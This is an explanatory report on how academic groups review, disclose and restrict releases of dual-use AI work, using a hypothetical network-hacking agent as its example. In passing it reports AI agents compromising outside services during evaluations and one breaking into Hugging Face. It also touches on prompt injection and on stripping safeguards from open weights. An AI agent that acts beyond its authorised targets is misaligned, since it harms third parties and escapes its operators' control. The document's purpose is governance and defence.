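# Safety Review, Disclosure and Use Restrictions in Academic AI Releases

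## Research releases and the parties who can review them

University and independent groups that study artificial intelligence publish code, trained models, datasets and records of their experiments along with their papers, so that others can check the results and build on them. Some of this material is dual use, meaning that people can use it for harm as well as benefit. For example, a program that finds weak points in a company's network can help an intruder as well as the company's own staff. Since at least 2019, AI researchers have argued about what a group should do before it releases such material, in particular who should assess it, whom the group should warn and what it may withhold. Many of the procedures they discuss come from older fields, chiefly medical research, biology and computer security.

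### What a release contains

A research artefact is anything that a group releases with a paper. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) listed the main forms: ready-to-run systems, source code, training data, trained models, the concept as the paper describes it, and ideas for harmful uses. They had fake audio, video and text in mind, but the list fits other AI research too. They call ready-to-run software a "product hazard" because it helps people with little skill, or with too little motive to go to the trouble otherwise. Code, data and models are a "data hazard" because they help people who have some technical ability but no access to good researchers. An "attention hazard" can arise without any files, because learning that something is possible can be enough for someone who had not thought of it.

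Suppose a university group has built an agent that tests networks for weaknesses. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can choose and carry out actions over several steps. This one scans a network, tries a password, reads the reply and picks the next thing to try. The group could publish any of five things: the scaffold, the prompts, a set of fine-tuned weights, the run logs and a description of one newly found software flaw.

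The scaffold is the code and prompts that turn a model into an agent. (This group keeps its prompts in separate files, so it could publish the code without them.) The obvious misuse is to point the scaffold at a network that the user has no permission to test. A scaffold that is harmless at release can also become dangerous later without any change to its code. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that users can often replace the model inside such a tool after its release, and that the original author cannot prevent this. The success rate of Cochise, a hacking scaffold by Happe and Cito, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that appeared around November 2025.

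The prompts contain much of the method. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to break into systems, and anyone with their own scaffold can reuse the prompts. If the group releases the model's numerical parameters as open weights, anyone can download, run and modify them, including to remove safeguards, and no provider monitors how they are used. This used to matter less for hacking agents, because only large commercial models behind a provider's interface were good enough. Happe and colleagues now cite work from 2026 in which small models on local machines give competitive results. Run logs record which attack steps worked, and they can contain passwords or personal data from the systems under test. The description of the flaw shows attackers what to target until users of the software install a fix.

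A release is hard to take back because the research group can delete its own repository but not the copies other people have made. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this pattern an "access ratchet", in which people's access to a technology grows and generally does not shrink again.

### Three harms

A project can do harm during the experiment, before the group publishes anything. *The Menlo Report*, an ethics guide for computing research (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012), describes a researcher who runs live malicious software to observe it. Even behind several layers of protection, the software could infect other people's computers. The people harmed may also be unwitting subjects of the study. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) recounts the "hypocrite commits" study, in which researchers tested whether they could introduce vulnerabilities into open-source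 software, experimenting on the Linux kernel without its developers' consent. Tests of AI agents can also harm outsiders. Happe and colleagues report that in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic compromised third parties' services while the companies were evaluating the agents' hacking ability. The companies were testing very strong models, but a university group that runs an agent on a test network takes the same kind of risk.

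Researchers can cause a different harm by making a flaw public, and that harm depends largely on timing. *The Menlo Report* points out that malicious actors may exploit the information faster than anyone else can repair the weakness. Researchers usually address this through coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish. This works because somebody owns the software and can write a patch.

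Later misuse of the artefact itself has no such owner. The author of a tool that exploits one specific flaw can contact the vulnerable party and wait for a fix. A general-purpose agent has no specific target, so there is nobody to contact. Happe and colleagues therefore consider disclosure practically infeasible for the agent itself, though they still want researchers to report each flaw it finds. For the invented group, even a perfectly handled report to the software's maker would not address later misuse of the scaffold.

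One case that Happe and colleagues cite is the July 2026 break-in at Thailand's Ministry of Finance, in which attackers used an open-source scaffold. The case is good evidence that attackers use freely available agent code, but Happe and colleagues do not trace the scaffold to a university, so it is weak evidence of how much academic releases contribute to misuse. Researchers who publish such agents have often assured readers that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks. Happe and colleagues think recent models have weakened that argument, and the Cochise figures suggest they are right.

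### Where the norms come from

The rules about harm during an experiment are the oldest. They go back to the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to the ethics of medical and behavioural research, which the Menlo Report adapted to computing. Dittrich and Kenneally first published the Menlo Report in December 2011, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, and amended it in August 2012 after public comment. It has four principles:

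- Respect for persons. People take part voluntarily and on the basis of informed consent, and researchers also respect those who are not targets of the research but feel its effects.
- Beneficence. Researchers do no harm, maximise probable benefits, minimise probable harms, and assess both systematically.
- Justice. They select subjects fairly and distribute the burdens and benefits of the research fairly.
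- Respect for law and public interest. They check the legal position, are open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The first three principles come from the Belmont Report. Dittrich and Kenneally added the fourth because many laws cover communications and data, these laws sometimes conflict, and it is often hard to tell whom a computing project affects.

The more important change was in scope. US federal rules protect the "human subject", a living individual about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A hospital attacked with a published tool does not fit that definition. The Menlo Report proposes asking instead whether the work could harm people, including those who are not its subjects, and it tells researchers to consider how malicious actors might use published results. It therefore covers all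 three harms. However, it recommends no enforcement mechanism, and the Department of Homeland Security has since archived it without a replacement. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found 36 that mentioned the report by name and 251 with reasoning that they could match to its principles.

The argument about misuse in AI became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and declined to publish the full version for fear of malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". MIT Technology Review reported that the company released a much smaller version at once and larger ones in steps. A day after the announcement, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s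 GPT-2* (2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only for publicity. Others objected on scientific grounds. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of thwarting reproducibility and Mark Riedl complained that the decision prevented replication. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

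OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers keep a vulnerability secret until a patch is available. The term fitted badly because nobody could issue a patch against fluent fake text. Delay could at most give people time to build defences. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) took this seriously as a reason to delay release.

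In 2020 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced impact statements, which are passages in a paper on the work's possible consequences for society. The conference's *Code of Ethics* now has separate parts for harms from the research process and for harmful consequences afterwards. This is much the same distinction as the one between an experiment that goes wrong and an artefact that somebody later misuses.

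### Who can intervene, and when

Six parties can change the course of a release, and most of them get one chance.

| Party | When it can act | What it can do then |
|---|---|---|
| The research group | At any time until publication | Redesign or drop the experiment; hold back any artefact |
| The university | Before the study begins, if a review board has jurisdiction | Refuse approval or demand changes |
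| The funder | When it awards the grant | Attach conditions, such as an ethics review |
| The affected company | Once it learns of the flaw | Write a fix and agree a publication date |
| The conference | After the authors submit the finished paper | Ask for changes or reject |
| The hosting platform | After the upload | Restrict or remove the files |

Only the research group is involved throughout a project, and it knows the work best. The Menlo Report therefore makes researchers responsible for pointing out risks and tells them not to leave this to outside reviewers. But the group also has the most to lose from a delay. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013) lists the pressures to publish before competitors, win tenure and deliver on grants.

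The university acts mainly through an institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research for risks to the people studied. In the United States, this review is mandatory for government-funded research on human subjects. The board must review approved studies of more than minimal risk again at least once a year and can stop them, so the university has more than one chance to intervene. It may have no such chance if a project doesn't involve human subjects. The hypothetical group, for example, tests its agent on its own machines and is not required to tell a board.

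Funders get involved even earlier. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that outside the United States, some kinds of funding require an ethics review that would otherwise be optional. But a grant proposal describes what a group hopes to build, so nobody can tell from it how well the agent will work two years later or which flaw it will find.

An affected company usually depends on the researchers to tell it about their work. The provider of a closed model can do more, because it can monitor use and block abuse while an agent runs on its servers. It loses that control when the user switches to open weights, and this research group has its own weights.

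Conferences review papers after the experiments are over. Several of the 24 security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed complained that ethical review mostly happens after submission, when the harm may already have occurred. The Linux study shows how badly this can go. The researchers consulted their IRB only when advised to do so during peer review, after the kernel's developers had already been part of the experiment. The board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper, which was later withdrawn amid wide criticism.

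A research group can post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, without submitting it to a conference, and can make its code repository public the same afternoon. By then, the funder's decision is years old, no board has had to review the work, and the software's maker knows only what the group has chosen to tell it. The hosting platform can review the files only after they are online and others can copy them. A pre-release review, an assessment of possible harm before publication that can change what the group releases, may therefore never take place unless the group arranges one itself. Many of the interviewees wanted a community-wide ethics body that researchers could consult while designing a study, but it remained unclear who would start, staff or pay for it.

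### Reproducibility against withholding

NeurIPS asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control their use. It also asks them to supply enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can include code, data and weights. These requests are in tension, and Whittlestone and Ovadya found the same tension in the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a set of principles for responsible AI. One principle calls for restricting public access where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while another calls for AI research to stay open to all.

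Suppose the invented group claims that its agent breaks into most of the networks in its test. A sceptical reader needs the scaffold, the prompts and the weights to repeat the test, and the logs to check whether the successes were real. Happe and colleagues ask authors to try every scaffold with at least two models, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model was responsible for the result. Outsiders can repeat that comparison only if they have the scaffold. But the same files let an attacker run the agent, and Happe and colleagues also observe that an attacker can see from open code which safeguards to remove.

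Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most disagreement over release to differing beliefs about three questions. The first is whether misuse is a worse risk than the concentration of AI research in a few wealthy groups and nations. The second is whether withholding works, given that another group may soon publish the same thing. The third, in 2019, was whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon enough to justify building new procedures. Later events have largely settled the third question, at least for hacking. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

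The other two are still open. Withholding releases hinders defenders as well as science. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use a closed Anthropic model to investigate. According to Happe and colleagues, the model's safeguards blocked the work, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always publish fully runnable systems, often for practical or commercial reasons, and that many papers lack the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. The invented group would therefore not be unusual if it withheld something. Withholding the description of the software flaw is fairly easy, since it can wait until a fix is out and science loses little by the delay. Withholding the weights is harder. Happe and colleagues generally favour open weights but would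 restrict access to models with offensive abilities to vetted users, and there will be no patch after which the group can lift that restriction.

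## Review of a project before and while it runs

### What an institutional review board can consider

Most US institutional review boards (IRBs) read the Common Rule, the federal regulation they apply, as covering only research about human beings, so research about an algorithm goes ahead without their review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that boards at their own university, Stanford, take this view and therefore do not review most AI research.

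Adding human participants would do little to bring later misuse under review. The US Department of Health and Human Services says that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs risks. Suppose the invented group from the previous section asks twenty system administrators to try its network-testing agent. The board would check how the group recruits the administrators, obtains their consent and stores their answers. It would have no mandate to ask what a criminal could do with the agent after release, although most of the risk comes from such misuse.

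Microsoft Research has run an ethics review programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Scholars have proposed a wider definition of "human subject", but review boards have not generally adopted it. Happe and colleagues suggest giving some boards a specific mandate to judge, before publication, how far a new security model could spread the ability to carry out attacks. In their example, researchers should not openly publish a model that can autonomously sabotage critical infrastructure, and should test it only in isolation.

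Bernstein and colleagues see some advantage in reviewing projects outside the institutional review board (IRB) system. Complex regulations determine much of what an IRB does, and they can turn review into a show of compliance. A new body not bound by those regulations can change its procedure as it learns.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel that considers the risks research projects pose to society. Its first partner was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards a few large grants to teams and many smaller "seed" grants. Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to research funding because most AI projects at Stanford need no board's approval, but researchers often seek funding. Unlike a voluntary checklist, the review also reaches applicants who would not have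 chosen to use it.

Applicants submit a statement, usually of a page or more, with the grant proposal. They first describe the risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. They also have to consider what happens if somebody else builds on the work or a company copies it. The ESR began to require principles and design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The group with the agent, for example, would have to name a principle, such as that an agent should attack only machines whose owner has agreed, and show how its design enforces this, rather than simply write that criminals already have better tools.

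HAI first carries out its ordinary merit review, then sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one from its broad field and one with a different background. The first panels included anthropologists, historians, philosophers and computer scientists. Each panellist writes comments and gives a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). Applicants see the comments but not the scores. The chairs use the scores to choose which proposals the panel discusses together.

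After that discussion, the panel clears some proposals at once and asks the remaining applicants to respond. The first comments are anonymous because panellists and applicants are colleagues. To preserve that anonymity, the chairs handle the exchange from then on. They pass the replies to the panellists, write back with an assessment, and arrange a meeting if email doesn't resolve the issues. The ESR then recommends for or against funding. HAI makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the process is complete.

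In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six of the large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, and it eventually supported every proposal. The panel regards rejection as a last resort, so its support for every proposal is not necessarily a sign of weakness. But the first year did not show whether HAI would follow a negative recommendation.

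The panel's demands were often mild. One team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The applicants conceded that authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that those states already had the data to train their own. Panellists objected that naming a malicious use does not prevent it, and that the applicants were assuming a malicious user would find other data more attractive. They still cleared the proposal without asking for a response. Another team, which planned to measure stress at work, at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers committed to explaining the privacy-preserving parts of their design in every paper from the project. Such explanations may influence other developers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore them.

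Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a later case that comes closer to the problem of a dangerous artefact. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement at the proposal stage, they found that somebody could use it to develop poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor what users did, and the panel encouraged them to go further. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop its own framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

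### What the evaluation found

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects (66%). Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty then spoke to 16 researchers from 15 projects between December 2020 and February 2021.

Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the ESR again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, Bernstein said he had expected substantial complaints about red tape. However, 37% of the researchers whom the panel had cleared without a response would take part again only if they had to.

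Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) published the evaluation in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Ethics and society review*. The 58% figure, the share of researchers who felt an influence, has a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%, which is wide because few researchers answered.

The interviews suggest that "influenced" covered many different things. Only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change to their project. One of them had moved privacy to the centre of the research question. Another had changed how the project dealt with privacy and dual use, the only change described in the interviews that plainly concerns misuse. Six more said it was too early to name a change but expected the process to shape their work. Five saw no effect, and one had already collected the data that the panel's comments were about.

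Self-reports like these can show that researchers found the process tolerable and that some remember changing their plans, but not that the ESR caused the changes or that the projects became safer. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few participants had applied to this grant programme because it included the review. The survey got no response from a third of the projects. The researchers who did respond had some reason to be polite about a body that may review their next grant. The interviews also took place too early to cover what the teams eventually released.

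The panellists' written comments are better evidence, because they do not depend on what applicants thought of the process. One member of the ESR team sorted the risks in all the statements and comments into 14 themes, and a second member independently sorted a sample with nearly identical results. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised an issue that the applicants had not discussed, so outside readers evidently notice things that a project team overlooks. Applicants brought up dual use in ten statements, and panellists raised dual-use concerns of their own on eight proposals.

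Panellists offered solutions less often. They suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for six proposals and a possible collaborator for two. A medical researcher complained that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, deciding whether the benefits of the work outweighed the harms.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. Its staff now identify "motivated misuse" as a risk in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias. In their letter to the NSF, they say it is often hard to prevent once a technology has left the lab. They do not report repeating the survey or following up on what the reviewed projects released, so the evidence of the ESR's effect still comes from its first year.

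### Funders and governments

Other funders ask for less. The NSF judges each proposal partly on its "broader impacts", but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria focus on benefits, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harms. The ESR team proposes that the NSF ask about potential harms in the same part of the application and recruit more reviewers to judge the answers. The team thinks adding one or two people to an existing panel may take less time than setting up a separate process like Stanford's.

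Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, already put every proposal in line for funding through ethics review, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants first filled in a checklist of ethics issues in their own project. At the European Research Council, staff then checked whether proposals without an immediate issue needed full screening. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, which support researchers' training and careers, most proposals on the main list went to screening automatically. At least two outside experts did the screening, and difficult cases could go on to a more detailed assessment. Stanford's results suggest that a check beyond the applicants' own is worthwhile, since applicants there missed something on most proposals.

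"Dual-use research of concern" is a life-sciences framework for managing research that somebody could misuse, for example for biological warfare. Happe and colleagues want to apply it to security research, with oversight similar to biosafety levels and stricter precautions for more dangerous work. They also note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits who can misuse a published method, while an attacker can start using an off-the-shelf language model for very little money. Precautions inside the research lab would therefore probably achieve less for a hacking agent than for a pathogen, unless the lab also restricted what it published.

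Governments have also tried export controls. In 2013, member states amended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, to cover intrusion software, which EU Regulation 2021/821 also covers. Critics objected that the rules hindered routine security work, such as reporting vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. After protests by researchers and large companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the amendment as originally written, and negotiators narrowed its scope to allow harmless security work. Such rules are hard to write because a description of an attack tool can also fit the material a researcher sends to a company so that it can fix a flaw.

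### Policies that research groups write for themselves

An independent research group may have no university board and no funder that asks about misuse. The only review its work gets may then be the one it does under its own publication policy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, works on the alignment problem, which is roughly how to make very capable AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) made most of MIRI's research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The announcement does not specify who makes that decision. The default applies to most results whatever they contain, so no particular sign of danger is needed to withhold them.

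MIRI's main argument was that nobody can easily predict whether an insight about alignment will also help people build more powerful AI. It gave two examples from mathematics. The first, interval arithmetic, keeps track of the error in a computer's calculations but does nothing to speed them up. If alignment research turned out to be like that, MIRI thought it should spread its results as widely as possible. The second was probability theory. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were like that, publishing them might speed up the development of the systems it was worried about, and the connection might take years to become visible.

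MIRI also had a psychological reason for its new policy. Its researchers expected to share whatever they found, so they held back from ideas before they had thought through the consequences. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats. The policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether to publish it. This is MIRI's impression of its own staff, without a comparison group, though the mechanism is plausible.

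MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. Other people could not build on results they had not seen, and might waste time rediscovering them. The drawbacks would be greater for a university group, since its students need publications to get jobs. By 2024, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority had become public communication and policy change, although it continued to support technical research. The 2018 announcement is therefore best read as a record of its reasoning at the time.

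EleutherAI, which described itself as volunteers working with donated computing power, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about model weights. *Why Release a Large Language Model* defended the group's plan to release a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. It first argued that some safety research, especially on how a model works inside, requires access to the model itself, which researchers without much money didn't have. It also argued that withholding the model would achieve little. It claimed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded groups could copy GPT-3, and several had already built something similar.

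The 99% figure is a guess for which EleutherAI offers no calculation, but the argument behind it is stronger. If capable attackers can already get something equivalent, one more copy adds little harm and may help defenders. This holds only if they can already get an equivalent of the particular artefact when it is released. EleutherAI could reasonably take some comfort from GPT-3 having been in use for a while without a catastrophe, but a group with a new hacking agent has no such record.

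EleutherAI ruled out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Size alone now looks like a poor test, since Happe and colleagues report that small local models are competitive at hacking. EleutherAI says its members discussed the risks extensively, but it doesn't specify who decides or what triggers a review.

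An outsider cannot tell from either document who could have stopped a release. A small university group could do better with a single page that names someone outside the project who must agree before any artefact goes public, and lists the events that require a fresh review, such as a change of model or the discovery of a real flaw. Publishing the page would let other people check whether the group follows it.

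### Review during the experiment

Approval at the start of a project is based on the researchers' plans, but those plans change. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying who could be affected at least twice, when researchers set their goals and again when they settle the detailed design. Researchers should then use what happens during the study to update their plans for reducing harm.

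One example from Davis and colleagues is EmNetTest, a tool that finds flaws in the software connecting embedded devices to networks. Besides the developers of that software, they consider the companies that build it into their products, the people who use those products, and attackers who could run the tool on other software to find unreported flaws. Their guide helps researchers draw up this list but leaves them to weigh the harms. USENIX Security, a leading conference, required a similar analysis with every submission for 2026, but by the time a paper is submitted, it is too late to change the experiment.

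The first review of an agent project can become outdated especially quickly. The hypothetical group might switch to a stronger model, give the agent a new tool, or find a real flaw in someone's product. An IRB requires a protocol amendment when a study's design changes. A group can change its model in an afternoon, but the ESR's design provides for another review only once a year, with the annual grant report.

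Review of such a project should also cover containment, the technical limits that keep an agent's actions inside the test. Neither of the university reviews described above is well suited to catching failures like those of 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic compromised outside services during evaluations. An IRB is unlikely to treat a risk to someone else's server as a risk to human subjects, and the ESR's instructions direct applicants mainly to bias, consent and the effects of a technology once it leaves the lab.

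Happe and colleagues want designers to build limits into the agent's architecture, so that it can't copy data out or perform a malicious operation without explicit human authorisation. But they warn against relying too much on human approval. An operator who hands over a task may not see the many steps the agent takes to complete it. The agent can also come across text that an attacker has planted to redirect it (prompt injection). Approval guards only against accidents, because a malicious user of the released tool can approve the attack.

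For the invented group, a reviewer could ask which machines the agent can reach, and have somebody outside the team check the answer by trying to connect to other machines. The reviewer would also need to know which actions require approval, and who can cut the connection if something goes wrong during an overnight run. The group's written promise to test only on its own machines would not be enough, because the agent chooses its own steps. The network has to block connections to any other machine.

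## Assessing what others could do with the release

Containment protects outsiders while the agent runs. A group that publishes the agent also has to consider what strangers will do with it, which it can do in five steps:

1. List every part of the artefact.
2. Name the people who might plausibly misuse each part, and their likely targets.
3. Ask what the part adds to the tools those people already have.
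4. Identify who could defend the targets.
5. Record the decision on each part and the harm that remains.

The list should be detailed, because a group can publish some parts and hold back others. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed AI systems that carry out research. Of the 24 systems that someone could run, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A hacking agent's logs can be more sensitive than its code. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, published logs of every command their agent issued and every reply it received, so that researchers without the hardware for a test network could study the attacks. Their targets were machines on a purpose-built practice network. A group that had tested its agent on a real company's network would have to clean such logs before publishing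 them.

### Finding the people affected

Davis and colleagues' guide for security researchers offers a method for identifying misusers, targets and defenders. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect the research or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders take part in the work or deal with the researchers, while indirect stakeholders only feel the consequences. A research team starts from the guide's list of 13 types, which includes software maintainers, people whose data appear in logs, end users, vulnerable populations and adversaries. The team then considers how its research methods affect who is exposed. For example, an interview study mainly exposes the people interviewed, while the evaluation of a tool exposes its developers and the operators of affected systems. Finally, the team writes down what could happen to each stakeholder.

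The hypothetical group from the earlier sections has built and tested a tool. Its direct stakeholders include the maker of the flawed software, anyone whose data the agent recorded, and the researchers themselves, who could face legal trouble. Its indirect stakeholders include attackers, the organisations they might attack, those organisations' customers, and other researchers who reuse the code. For the "vulnerable populations" entry, the group should consider a small clinic without security staff as well as an average company.

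The line between direct and indirect stakeholders is not always clear. Davis and colleagues count attackers as direct stakeholders when they discuss EmNetTest, their tool for finding flaws in embedded devices, but as indirect ones in their summary of the same example. This hardly matters as long as attackers are on the list. Even a successful defence can cause harm that is easy to miss. In another of their examples, a study of methods for checking memory safety, operators may have to take systems offline to install the fixes that the research prompts.

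Here is how the group might fill in the first four steps:

| Part | Possible misuser and target | What it might add | Who could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A criminal with little skill, against small firms | Coordination of long attacks | Each firm's administrator |
| Prompts | Someone with their own scaffold, against the same firms | A tested order of attack | Each firm's administrator |
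| Fine-tuned weights | An attacker whose model provider would block the work | A hacking model that nobody monitors | Each firm's administrator |
| Run logs | Anyone who finds a working password in them, against the machine's owner | Access that no public tool gives | The group, by removing passwords before release |
| Flaw description | A skilled attacker, against users of the software | A target unknown to others | The software's maker, with a patch |

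Davis and colleagues illustrate the method with four papers from their own lab but do not test whether it helps other teams notice more.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what was already possible without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to open weights in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asking how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. An assessor must therefore describe the existing risk and defences before claiming that a release adds risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their framework as a process in which the assessor begins by specifying the threat and ends by stating the uncertainties and assumptions.

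A simple estimate makes the idea concrete:

**Added harm = number of potential misusers × change in their chance of success × loss per success**

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 200 people would each use the invented group's scaffold to attack one small firm over the next year. With the tools they already have, 2% would succeed, and with the scaffold 5% would. Each success costs the victim $100,000, so the release adds 200 × 0.03 × $100,000, or $600,000, of harm. Suppose also that 150 firms would use the scaffold to find and fix their own weaknesses, saving an average of $2,000 each, or $300,000 in total. On these numbers the group should not publish the scaffold.

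Suppose criminals already trade a similar tool that gives them a 4.5% chance of success without the release. Releasing the scaffold would then add only half a percentage point, or 100,000 dollars of harm. Honest firms do not use the criminal tool, so the release would still save them 300,000 dollars. Since the savings exceed the added harm, the group should publish.

The conclusion reverses again if the similar tool is free and legal, because firms can then use it too and the scaffold adds less for them. If the firms' saving shrinks in the same proportion as the attackers' gain, the saving falls to 50,000 dollars.

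| Similar tool already available to | Attackers' chance, before and after release | Added harm (dollars) | Firms' saving (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% and 5% | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Criminals only | 4.5% and 5% | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Everybody | 4.5% and 5% | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The argument that attackers already have an equivalent is therefore incomplete. It supports release when defenders lack one. If defenders have one too, the release does little harm and little good, and may not change the balance between the two sides.

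The formula can also understate the harm from an agent, because an agent makes attempts cheap. The cheaper of the two models that Happe and Cito tested cost an average of $1.75 an hour to run. Suppose criminals already have a similar tool, but the easier scaffold leads them to make 400 attempts instead of 200. Successes then rise from 9 (4.5% of 200) to 20 (5% of 400), and the added harm is $1.1 million instead of $100,000. The count of attempts should also include those by newcomers who would not have attacked anyone without the tool.

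### What researchers have measured

Researchers seldom measure any of these quantities. Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, scams and disinformation, and found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They considered it low for some uses, such as the automated detection of software flaws, but a group should not rely on that February 2024 judgment now. Happe and colleagues report that a single 2026 release of the Firefox browser included 271 fixes thanks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

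Tests of agents have improved since 2024, but they usually measure success only with the tool, not without it. Happe and Cito ran Cochise five times with each of two models, and with both models the agent took over the whole practice network in three of the five runs. These results do not show how a criminal would have done without Cochise, how many criminals would try, or what a victim would lose. Happe and colleagues conclude from model providers' abuse reports that attackers mostly use language models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. This helps a little, but nobody can calculate a change in the success rate from it.

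The group can measure part of the baseline by running the same model in a simple general-purpose scaffold on the same test network. Happe and Cito did something close to this in pilot runs with mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold for programming tasks. It broke in but did not complete the later stages of the attack. They reasonably treat the result as an observation about one scaffold and one model at one time. Still, it fits poorly with their justification for releasing Cochise, which is that its offensive capability comes from the language model rather than from their code. If a simpler scaffold got stuck where Cochise did not, the code probably contributed some of that capability.

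A team with no good data can still try a low and a high value for each quantity. In the invented example, the decision depends mainly on what attackers and defenders already have, so the group should spend its time finding that out.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain if they can apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Defenders gain if an effective fix exists and they can spread it at a reasonable cost.

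Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers may find the flaw independently, and once the developer has written a patch, every user can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers cannot assume that publishing their own work will also help defenders more. Someone using a voice-cloning system, for instance, can exploit people's trust in familiar voices, which a software update cannot remove.

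The invented group's release contains both kinds of material. The flaw description fits the software pattern. The scaffold mostly exploits ordinary weaknesses such as reused passwords and neglected updates. The remedies are well known, but each firm has to apply them itself, and publishing the scaffold does little to make that easier. Some firms will test themselves and improve, but those that never hear of the paper will be most at risk.

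Happe and colleagues expect autonomous hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, but their evidence on defenders is mixed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used networking tool, received so many worthless AI-generated vulnerability reports that the share of valid ones fell from a long-term rate of 15% to 5% in 2025. They stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The quality then improved so much that they now spend several hours a day on good reports. Firefox's developers identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025.

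The Firefox figures show that defenders can gain a great deal from a strong model. They are weaker evidence for open publication, because Anthropic had limited public access to the model that Mozilla used. Mozilla also has engineers who can fix the flaws a model finds, and small firms usually don't.

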